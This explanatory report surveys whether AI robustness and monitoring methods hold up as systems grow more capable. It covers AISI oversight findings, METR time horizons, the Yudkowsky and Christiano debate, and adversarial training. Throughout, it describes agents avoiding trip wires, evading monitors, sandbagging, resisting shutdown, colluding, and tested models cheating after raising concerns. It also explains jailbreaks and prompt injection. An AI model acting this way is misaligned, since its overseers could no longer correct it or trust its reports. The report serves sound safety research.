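# Whether Robustness and Monitoring Techniques Remain Effective as AI Systems Grow More Capable

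## What the methods do and what it means for them to keep working

Robustness and monitoring techniques are meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Robustness techniques make a system behave correctly when someone tries to mislead it, and monitoring techniques track what it does and intervene. Researchers developed most of these techniques on image classifiers and on language models much weaker than today's, and it is unclear whether they will keep working as AI systems become more capable. This matters because developers already depend on them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature on overseeing AI systems. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI's summary of that work, reports that existing techniques largely work on current systems but depend on properties that later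 systems may lack, such as reasoning in text that people can read.

### Classifiers, language models and agents

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat", "stop sign" or "tumour". It learns from pictures that people have labelled, by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, called weights, until its labels match theirs. The simplest classifiers do one narrow task. For example, a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, can recognise digits and little else.

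A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge body of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps by using tools, running code or browsing. The software that connects a model to its tools is called a scaffold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that in late 2024, when the gap was widest, the best scaffolds raised average success on a software-engineering benchmark by almost 40% over the best minimally equipped model. Capability, meaning the difficulty and length of the tasks a system can complete, therefore depends on the whole system and not just the model. A safeguard that passed its tests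 on a bare model may later have to work on the same model with better tools.

The move from classifiers to agents also lets mistakes cause harm more directly, because an agent with access to a company's servers can act on its own errors, whereas a wrong label does harm only when someone acts on it.

### Robustness, monitoring and interpretability

Robustness is correct behaviour in conditions that tend to cause errors, above all under deliberate attack. The classic attack is the adversarial example, an input altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which researchers generate attacks on the model and use them to train it to withstand such attacks. Language models face two further kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions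 in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model then follows them against its user's wishes. Developers defend against both with more training and with filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers have long complained that defences are not tested hard enough. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) objected that most research considered only tiny changes to an input, although someone disguising malware only needs the detector to miss it and has no reason to keep the file close to a harmless one. A fair test uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to beat.

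Monitoring observes a system without changing it. A monitor is a program, usually another model, that reviews a system's activity and flags what looks harmful, so that software can block the action or a person can review it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes a now common arrangement in which a language model reviews an agent's tool calls and their results, its chain of thought, or both, alongside ordinary network security. How well this can work depends on the system's monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which an observer can tell from the available evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Reasoning text is useful evidence because it may reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, though *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI,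 Redwood Research and other organisations, concedes that reading it lets some misbehaviour through. Older security tools are still useful. During a hacking test that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable, a model tried to cheat by running code on an outside internet service to reach AISI's testing infrastructure, and the attempt set off a security alert. AISI found no damage and no leak.

Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal computations represent and do. A model turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results, called activations, carry information that the output may omit. One simple tool is the probe, a small classifier that uses activations to detect a property such as deception. A researcher trains it on activations from cases where the model deceives and cases where it does not. A probe that runs while the system is in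 use is also a monitor, so interpretability and monitoring overlap. Because a probe reads activations rather than text, it can work when the model writes nothing down. However, it needs good labelled examples, and the model must represent the property in a form that a small classifier can detect. AISI lists human-interpretable internal representations among the properties that may not last.

### True and false positives

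Filters, monitors and probes all miss some harmful cases and flag some harmless ones. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

In an invented example, a company's agents perform 100 harmful actions and 100,000 harmless ones in one week. A monitor gives each action a suspicion score, and the company chooses how high a score must be to raise an alarm.

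| Alarm setting | Harmful actions flagged | True positive rate | Harmless actions flagged | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 of 100 | 90% | 1,000 of 100,000 | 1% | 8% |
| Strict | 60 of 100 | 60% | 100 of 100,000 | 0.1% | 38% |

Both rows describe the same monitor. The sensitive setting catches 50% more harmful actions, but staff must sort through 1,090 alarms to find 90 real ones. A true positive rate is therefore of little use without the matching false positive rate. Because harmless actions greatly outnumber harmful ones, even a low false positive rate can produce more alarms than staff can handle. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted detectors with few misses and few false alarms because operators who hear too many alarms start to ignore them.

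The false positive rate is easier to measure than the true positive rate. Ordinary traffic is nearly all harmless, so an operator can estimate the false positive rate from a normal week. Estimating the true positive rate requires cases known to be harmful, which somebody has to find or make. When AISI built a monitor for cheating in its own evaluations, it revised the monitor several times to cut false alarms and then checked it against cheating that staff had identified by hand. AISI treats the resulting counts as a lower bound because the monitor may have missed some cases. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested making harmful cases by planting hidden flaws in a model and checking whether the detector finds them. Both approaches measure detection only for kinds of harm that somebody already knew to look for.

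### What "does it scale?" can mean

To say that a safety method "scales" can mean several things, and a method can scale well in one sense and badly in another.

In the simplest sense, a method keeps working if it performs as well on a larger model as on a smaller one, given the same amount of computing power, labelled examples and staff time. This question arises even when nobody is trying to defeat the method. A researcher can test it by repeating one measurement across models of different sizes, for instance by training the same kind of probe on each and comparing true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

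The methods face a harder test when an opponent is trying to defeat them. The opponent may be an outside attacker with better tools than before, or the supervised system itself, if it has come to pursue something its overseers would stop. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. AISI counts this as a sign that safeguards are improving, but its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. The fortyfold figure also measures the work of human experts, so it doesn't show how well the same safeguards would hold up against attackers who had automated that work.

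The opponent can also be the supervised system itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposed "trip wires", which are weaknesses that designers plant on purpose and monitor. If an agent exploits one, the designers detect it and stop the agent. But the paper warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm elsewhere. The designers would then see no warning from the agent they most needed to catch. A larger agent with no motive to hide anything would not evade the trip wire in this way, so testing a method on larger models cannot replace testing it against an opponent.

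Stakes can rise while the model and the attacker stay the same. A monitor that misses one in ten harmful actions may be good enough for an agent that tidies spreadsheets but far from adequate for one that controls part of an electricity grid. AISI ties potential harm to both the agent's access and the setting it works in. Developers can widen that access quickly without changing the model.

Demonstrating high reliability also takes many test cases. If a monitor misses one harmful case in a thousand, its chance of catching all of n independent cases is 0.999^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. To rule out a miss rate that high with 95% confidence, an evaluator therefore needs to test about 3,000 harmful cases without a single miss. This calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the ones the monitor will meet in use, and an attacker has every reason to make sure they do not.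 Developers can combine such evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Evidence that is sufficient for one use may fall well short for another.

### Two early agendas

Amodei and colleagues raised the question when there was much less to supervise and the celebrated AI systems played Go and video games. Their running example was an imaginary robot that cleans offices. They listed five problems: avoiding side effects, avoiding "reward hacking" (a system earning a high score by means its designer did not intend), overseeing a system when thorough checks are impractical, exploring safely, and staying reliable when inputs differ from the training data. Methods already existed for some of these problems, and they asked how far those methods would scale as systems became larger, more autonomous and less confined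 to one domain. They used "robustness" chiefly to mean handling unfamiliar inputs. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, for example, does very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its errors. They discussed deliberate attacks mainly as a threat to learned reward functions.

Five years later Hendrycks and colleagues made robustness and monitoring two of their four headings, next to alignment and the safety of the wider setting in which AI operates. They chose problems they expected to get worse as models became more capable, or to get harder during the decade for other reasons. They based this partly on the fact that models had begun to surprise their makers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had gained the ability to do arithmetic as it grew, although nobody had explicitly taught it. They thought some new abilities might be impossible to monitor, and cited a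 computer simulation whose digital organisms evolved to detect when they were being observed and "play dead" until the observation stopped. In 2021 the idea that future models might behave similarly was conjecture. A model's recognition that it is being tested is now called evaluation awareness, and deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging.

### How far capability has moved

The most widely used measure of the change is the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. For a task that takes people time t,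 the predicted chance is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. That is nearly five doublings in twenty months, and METR puts the pace at a doubling about every 3.6 months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives two figures from between those dates, about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later.

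A 27-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long it takes a person, not how long a model can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model can fail tasks shorter than its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer to a project. The tasks are tidier than most paid work, and agents do worse on messier ones.

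The estimates are also rough at the top of the range. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's older task set had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR calls estimates above 16 hours on that set unreliable. METR (2026) found that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Each doubling of the horizon also may not represent an equal increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the two-to-thirty-minute range, his curve is close to the straight line that METR assumes. The correction therefore mainly reduces the progress measured before 2025 and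 has little effect on the growth since.

None of these doubts is large enough to make a 27-fold rise small, and AISI's separate tests also found a large rise. On its software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025.

This makes the date of a safety method's test important. A result from the summer of 2025 describes models like GPT-5, with horizons of a couple of hours, and the models now in use handle tasks roughly ten times as long. The 50% threshold also matters, because a method that works half the time is useful to an attacker who can try again, while a safeguard that works half the time is close to useless. METR does not report horizons at 99% reliability, since that would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones could skew the result. Time horizons also measure skill at technical work,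 mostly software. A model's ability to reason without writing out its steps, or to recognise a test, has to be measured separately and may grow faster or slower than its skill with code.

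## Why greater capability might defeat a safety method, and why it might not

Greater capability defeats a filter, a probe or a monitor only if something the method depends on changes as systems become more capable. A longer time horizon, for example, is not enough by itself. Such a change can happen in four main ways, and researchers disagree about how likely they are and whether developers would notice in time.

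### Four ways a method can stop working

Some methods depend on a property of today's systems that nobody designed as a safety feature. Monitoring a model's written reasoning works partly because models need to "think out loud" on some tasks, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains. If a model could do those tasks without writing out its reasoning, the monitor would have nothing to read, even if the model were not deceptive.

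A method can also fail because its opponent improves. That opponent may be an outside attacker or the supervised system itself, which ordinary training can accidentally make better at evasion. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that training a model not to set off a detector of bad intentions partly teaches it to have fewer bad intentions and partly teaches it to have ones the detector misses.

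Overseers may also fail to understand what a system does even when they can see all of it. An engineer can read every line that an agent changes in a power grid's software and still miss what the changes do together. Yudkowsky thinks this is unavoidable for the most valuable work, because a system whose plans people can fully check is weaker than people in that field. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on research into automation, argues that long use of automated systems also wears down the critical thinking that oversight requires. It adds that agent software gives users almost none of the tools they need to check the agents' work.

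Finally, a system can behave well in every situation its developers tested and badly in one they did not. More capable systems reach more untested situations because they have options that weaker systems lack, such as, in one of Yudkowsky's examples, a real opportunity to escape their operators' control. A weak system never has that opportunity, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what a stronger one would do.

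Researchers can test for some of these changes more easily than others. They can measure how much a model does without written reasoning, attack their own defences, and plant errors in a system's work to see whether reviewers find them. But they can't directly test how a system behaves in situations they haven't thought of, and the best-known pessimistic argument is mostly about such situations.

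### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, set out that argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that at some point an AI system will start to perform well far outside its training, enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He expects that its alignment, the extent to which it pursues the goals its designers intended, will not carry over. He calls this scenario the "sharp left turn".

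The argument rests on a difference between how training shapes skills and how it shapes goals. False beliefs lead to failed predictions whatever the task, and training corrects them. Many different tasks therefore teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and skills learnt on one set of tasks transfer to others. Training does not correct goals in the same way. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, the system may end up with either one. Some constraints also conflict with the system's own reasoning. For example, almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody shuts the system down, so a system that reasons well about its goal will find reasons to resist shutdown, even if it had learnt to accept it.

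Soares illustrates this with an imaginary team called OpenMind. The team trains AI systems in video games and simulations to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the team concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities extend far beyond its training. It keeps its improved reasoning but starts trying to avoid shutdown, deceiving its operators when that helps.

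His real-world comparison is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and this gave humans appetites for food and sex. When people became able to reason about reproduction in the abstract, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument and adds reasons to think the failure would be final. Developers cannot let a system make lethal mistakes and then correct it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope the result holds in dangerous ones. If it doesn't, he expects everyone to die. He also expects fast gains in capability to break many safety properties at about the same time. That would undermine the usual practice of stacking several imperfect safeguards, which only helps if they don't all fail together. He says people could solve the problem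 with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

This argument applies more directly to some methods than others. Training produces both a system's refusals and its goals, so the refusals could fail along with the goals. A separate monitor is meant for cases where the system's goals have gone wrong. Concluding that monitors will fail too requires a further assumption, either that the system can evade them or that nobody can understand its plans. Yudkowsky asserts both, but mostly about systems much more intelligent than people.

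### Learning from earlier failures

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first attempt that could end in catastrophe. But he thinks they can learn a great deal beforehand by studying small-scale alignment failures and fixing what goes wrong. He also sees no reason why a system must make one big leap from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training it as its capability gradually rises. Yudkowsky expected systems to begin deliberately deceiving their programmers at the superintelligent level, but Christiano thinks researchers can study even this in advance.

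Christiano considers evolution a weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape training. He prefers to compare training to animal breeding. He thinks breeders who selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have succeeded across the present range of human behaviour, though the process might fail far beyond it.

A reader commenting on Soares's post raised a different doubt, about timing. Even if skill at science and the determined pursuit of goals share one underlying structure, an AI system might become very good at science long before it becomes determined to avoid shutdown. Similarly, mass and energy are equivalent, but anyone who predicted before the Industrial Revolution that growing energy supplies would soon let people create matter in bulk would have been wrong.

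Evidence since 2022 favours Christiano on one point. AISI reports that the most advanced models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so researchers can study an early form of the problem in systems they can still correct. Yudkowsky's wider prediction, that many other problems will appear only later, remains untested. Soares wrote in 2022 that good scores on alignment tests would not reassure him, because he expected them before the turn. He said he might change his mind if systems passed certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he did not specify the thresholds, so the large capability gains since then do little to settle the matter.

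Gradual progress also helps only if it is slow enough to learn from. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If researchers need a year to find a failure, fix it and test the fix, they will apply that fix to systems with a horizon about ten times as long as when they started. Christiano concedes much of this. He expects AI to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it within years, possibly months. He also warns that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures will not force them to solve it.

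Progress may not stay gradual. A contributor to the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes steady improvement up to AI that can do research on its own, then a jump to superintelligence. Any plan to use these early AI researchers to build the defences would then require developers to pause at that stage for long enough to do so.

### Using stronger models for defence

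Christiano expects AI to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists several ways automating AI research could improve oversight. AI could take over routine coding and experiments, leaving researchers more time to supervise, and could speed up the development of automated oversight tools. Agents also produce logs, reasoning text and activations that make their work easier to audit than a person's. Developers can monitor agents continuously, which people would not accept. More capable systems may also make fewer mistakes.

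Attackers and misaligned systems benefit from greater capability too. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* treats oversight as a race in which more advanced AI is better both at evading monitors and at building them. AI's help with building monitors is useful only if the AI cooperates, and overseers can ensure cooperation only while they can still catch and correct uncooperative behaviour. If they fall behind, they lose the AI help they were using to keep up. An early lead or deficit could therefore become permanent, so defenders who rely on stronger models need to obtain trustworthy ones in advance.

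Defenders would also have an advantage if checking work were easier than doing it. Christiano says that this is true in nearly every field of research and development. Yudkowsky answers that people cannot work out the consequences of a plan that relies on facts they do not know. They are describing different kinds of tasks. A reviewer can run a program's tests or go through a proof line by line, but nobody can quickly check a plan whose effects take a decade to appear. Christiano's list of unsolved difficulties includes harmful actions that people would not recognise as harmful for many years. His claim therefore holds best for work that has an easy and reliable test, and much of what agents do in open-ended settings lacks such a test.

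Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about using AI systems to check one another. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent systems would cooperate with each other and leave people out. Christiano thinks developers don't have to rely on a monitor's motives, because they can train it to compete, for example by rewarding it for raising convincing objections to another system's proposals. For this to work, someone must be able to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

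### If models misbehave less often

Better alignment could make a weaker monitor acceptable, because the monitor would have less to catch. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. Whether the safety gains make up for the weaker monitoring depends on the size of each.

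Current models still misbehave without encouragement. In a set of cybersecurity tests, AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. AISI warned that the harm could grow even if models cheated no more often, because more capable models could find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

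An invented example shows how these quantities combine. A company's agents complete 10 million runs a month, and 1 run in 100,000 is harmful. Its monitor has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Later the company has ten times as many runs, and the monitor's true positive rate has fallen to 70% because the agents are more capable. The number of missed harmful runs is the number of runs, times the share that are harmful, times the share of harmful runs that the monitor fails to flag.

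| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per month | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Harmful runs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful runs flagged | 95 | 700 |
| Harmful runs missed | 5 | 300 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 0.7% |

Misses rise sixtyfold, because there are ten times as many runs and the miss rate rises sixfold, from 5% to 30%. If checking an alarm takes five minutes, the company needs about five full-time reviewers at first and more than fifty later.

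Better alignment could bring misses back down to five a month only if it made harmful runs 60 times rarer, or about 1 in 6 million. It would barely reduce false alarms, because there would be just as many harmless runs to trigger them. A stricter alarm setting would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

The company would also find it hard to confirm that its agents had improved this much. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 run in 6 million is harmful, it would need about 18 million randomly chosen runs that it knew to be harmless. It could not rely on the monitor's own counts. If the monitor's true positive rate fell from 95% to 70% without anyone noticing, and the agents behaved as before, the monitor would flag 26% fewer harmful runs, which would look like an improvement in alignment.

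### What AISI found in *Loss of Oversight*

Soares, Yudkowsky and Christiano argue mostly from general principles. AISI instead examined the methods in use and what each depends on, through 25 interviews with experts from leading AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. It published the full results in May 2026 as *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The report covers tests before a system's release, monitoring during use, and investigation after an incident.

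The report examines five sources of evidence about what an AI system is doing.

| Source of evidence | What makes it useful now | How it could degrade |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Some harmful actions are obviously incriminating, and models have limited ability to game tests | Models recognise tests and change what they do |
| Chain of thought | Models often reason in text that people can read | Models reason inside their internal state instead |
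| Activations and internal circuits | People can interpret some of what models represent | Concepts shift during training or have no human equivalent |
| Memory | Systems store memories as text | Systems store memories as numbers, or keep changing their weights during use |
| Honesty training | Developers can train models to admit misbehaviour | Models are honest in training but not in use |

Across these sources, the authors identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. They rated the likelihood of each on a scale used by British intelligence analysts, on which "likely" means a 55–75% chance. According to Taylor's online summary of the report, each rating is the chance that the problem reaches its stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. Severity has four levels, from low to extremely high, with the highest meaning substantial damage to a source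 of evidence and no clear fallback. The ratings do not cover systems far more intelligent than people, so they neither support nor contradict Yudkowsky's predictions about such systems.

The ratings are judgements, and the authors call any single pathway uncertain. They base their conclusion that oversight will probably degrade without intervention on all the pathways together. If twenty independent pathways each had a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be 88%. The real pathways are probably not independent, because a single change in how developers build models could cause several at once. That dependence makes it less likely that at least one occurs but more likely that many occur together, which is worse for a developer relying on several layers of defence. Taylor recommends research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail for the same reasons.

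The authors think none of the newer methods is ready to fill the gap. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced ways of examining a model's internals are still experimental. Training models to be honest is also at an early stage, although many of the experts thought it could become a central part of oversight with enough effort.

Taylor is fairly positive about the present. He writes that people can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave, often by reading their reasoning or because the models admit it. Undesired behaviour that the model is unaware of, such as some hidden backdoors, is usually much harder to find. He thinks the overseers' job may have been easy so far, and he names growing capability as the main threat.

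The experts disagreed on several points that affect how much oversight will remain possible. One was whether models that reason in their internal state will replace models that reason in text. This partly depends on developers, who can choose to keep models reasoning in text, as the paper recommends where possible. Another was whether monitoring a system's actions, and blocking or undoing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm. If not, before releasing a system, developers need stronger evidence that it is aligned.

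The experts interviewed also disagreed about how meaningful the results from "honeypots" are. These are staged situations that evaluators use to draw out a model's misaligned behaviour. The experts disagreed, too, about whether a model trained to be honest will stay honest in real use, since it may learn only to do what earns reward during training. They also differed on how far models will come to use concepts that people lack, and how much this would matter.

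AISI has since checked some of these properties in the models it tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published seven months after *Loss of Oversight*, reports that many of them are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

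## Adversarial robustness in image classifiers and game-playing programs

Researchers have attacked and repaired image classifiers for more than a decade, so these systems offer the longest record of how defences hold up as models grow and attackers adapt. Go programs add a case in which the system is far more skilled than any human. In both cases the attacker is outside the system, and a classifier has no plans to conceal, so this record mostly concerns attackers who improve and provides little evidence about systems that evade their own overseers.

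### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as "cat", "truck" and "horse". Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An attacker who can work out how the classifier's error responds to each number can nudge every number in the direction that increases the error. Usually no number may change by more than 8/255, about 3% of its range. People seldom notice a change that small, but RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists an ordinary classifier that labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 0% of attacked ones. The second figure is called robust accuracy.

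Adversarial training tries to raise robust accuracy by putting the attack inside the training process. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its objective as

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution that the labelled pictures come from. E is the average over D. The classifier f has weights θ. δ is the attacker's change to the picture, and S is the set of allowed changes, here those that move no pixel value by more than 8/255. The loss L grows as the classifier's answer gets further from y. The inner part finds the allowed change that makes the loss largest, and the outer part finds the weights that keep the average of these largest losses as low as possible.

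Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it, typically with ten small steps that each increase the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that such a training step takes nine times as much computation as a normal one. The classifier learns to withstand the attacks that the approximation finds, which may not be the worst ones. Developers also have to choose S in advance, so a classifier trained against slight changes to every pixel has not been trained against a sticker placed on a stop sign.

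Robust classifiers also do worse on ordinary pictures. In *VanillaBench* (2026), they labelled between 82% and 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with more than 99% for the undefended reference model. A company that expects few attacks may reasonably decide that the added robustness isn't worth the lost accuracy.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because an untried attack might still succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, 2019) derives a guarantee for randomised smoothing. This method runs a classifier on many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added, and outputs the most common class. A small deliberate change to the picture shifts every noisy copy by the same small amount, so it can change the vote only slightly, and the winning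 class stays the same if its lead is large enough.

The formula for how large a change the vote can absorb is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The standard deviation of the noise is σ. On a noisy copy, the winning class has a probability of at least p_A, and every other class at most p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. R is the certified radius, and no change smaller than R can alter the answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number.

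Suppose σ is 0.5, the winning class gets 90% of the vote and one other class gets the remaining 10%. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. With a vote of 99% to 1%, R rises to 1.16. An attacker who changes every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by the full 8/255 makes a change of size 1.74, which neither certificate covers. To cover it at the same σ, the winning class would need about 99.97% of the vote.

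More noise raises σ but makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures against changes of size 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a picture, alters each number by about a third of 1/255. The method estimates the vote from a finite sample, so its guarantee has a small, known chance of error, and it needs thousands of runs for each picture.

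A robustness certificate holds however skilled the attacker is, so it is the only evidence here that better attackers cannot weaken. But it covers only the kind of change its formula measures, and it guarantees that the answer stays the same even if that answer is wrong.

### How published defences fell

Most other defences were supported only by experiments, and many of those experiments were too weak. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. They found that seven worked by spoiling the gradient, the information about which direction increases the classifier's error. Standard attacks follow the gradient, so they failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Attacks that worked around the damaged gradient defeated six of the seven defences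 completely and the seventh partly, but adversarial training held up under the examination.

Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues still broke thirteen more defences whose designers had tried such attacks. Designers who want their defence to work may stop looking for weaknesses too early.

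One partial remedy was to stop relying on designers to choose the attacks used to test their own defences. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The RobustBench benchmark runs it on every entry, flags results that look unreliable, and replaces a score when somebody finds a stronger attack. In its CIFAR-10 table, four defences from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.4%.

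A defence can do well on a fixed test and still fail against other attacks. One RobustBench entry from 2021 scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but dropped to 64.20% when evaluators added attack images made against a related model. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. MeanSparse would lead the table on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but an attack adapted to it lowered its score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second.

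The same difficulty affects the newest results. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, added random noise to each picture and then smoothed it with a filter before an adversarially trained classifier saw it. Their best model reached 74.32% under standard AutoAttack, above the leaderboard's record of 73.71%, but only 73.00% under a version that allows for the randomness in the defence. They suspect that a spoiled gradient accounts for some of the extra robustness they measured against larger changes. The method still improved robustness against an attack they designed to get around that problem, so it probably does help, though it doesn't clearly beat the record.

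### What more computing power buys

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are toy problems by the standards of current AI. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained classifier that started the modern line of work in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best robust accuracy rose to 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024, and the 2024 model still led in April 2026. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%.

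The 73.71% model came from Bartoldson and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the problem remained unsolved only because nobody had used enough computing power. They trained classifiers with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures, and fitted the results to a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the resources used:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

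In this formula, L is the loss on a mixture of attacked and ordinary pictures, N is the number of weights, and D is now the number of training pictures. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, and E is the error that remains however large they become. Bartoldson and colleagues also let B and E depend on the quality of the generated pictures.

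The law implied that the previous record-holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A model with 79 million weights then beat it by about a percentage point using the same amount of computation. The law also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfect data. Reaching human level would require about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10^21 for the paper's record model. Running that many operations on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time would take an estimated 3,000 years.

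Over the range tested so far, more training compute has improved robust accuracy steadily but slowly. Stalder and colleagues fitted a straight line to earlier results, and it rises by roughly four percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Their own method starts higher but gains only about three points per tenfold increase, so its advantage shrinks as models grow.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether the 90% ceiling was real by having three team members label the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy was 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a convincing picture of something else.

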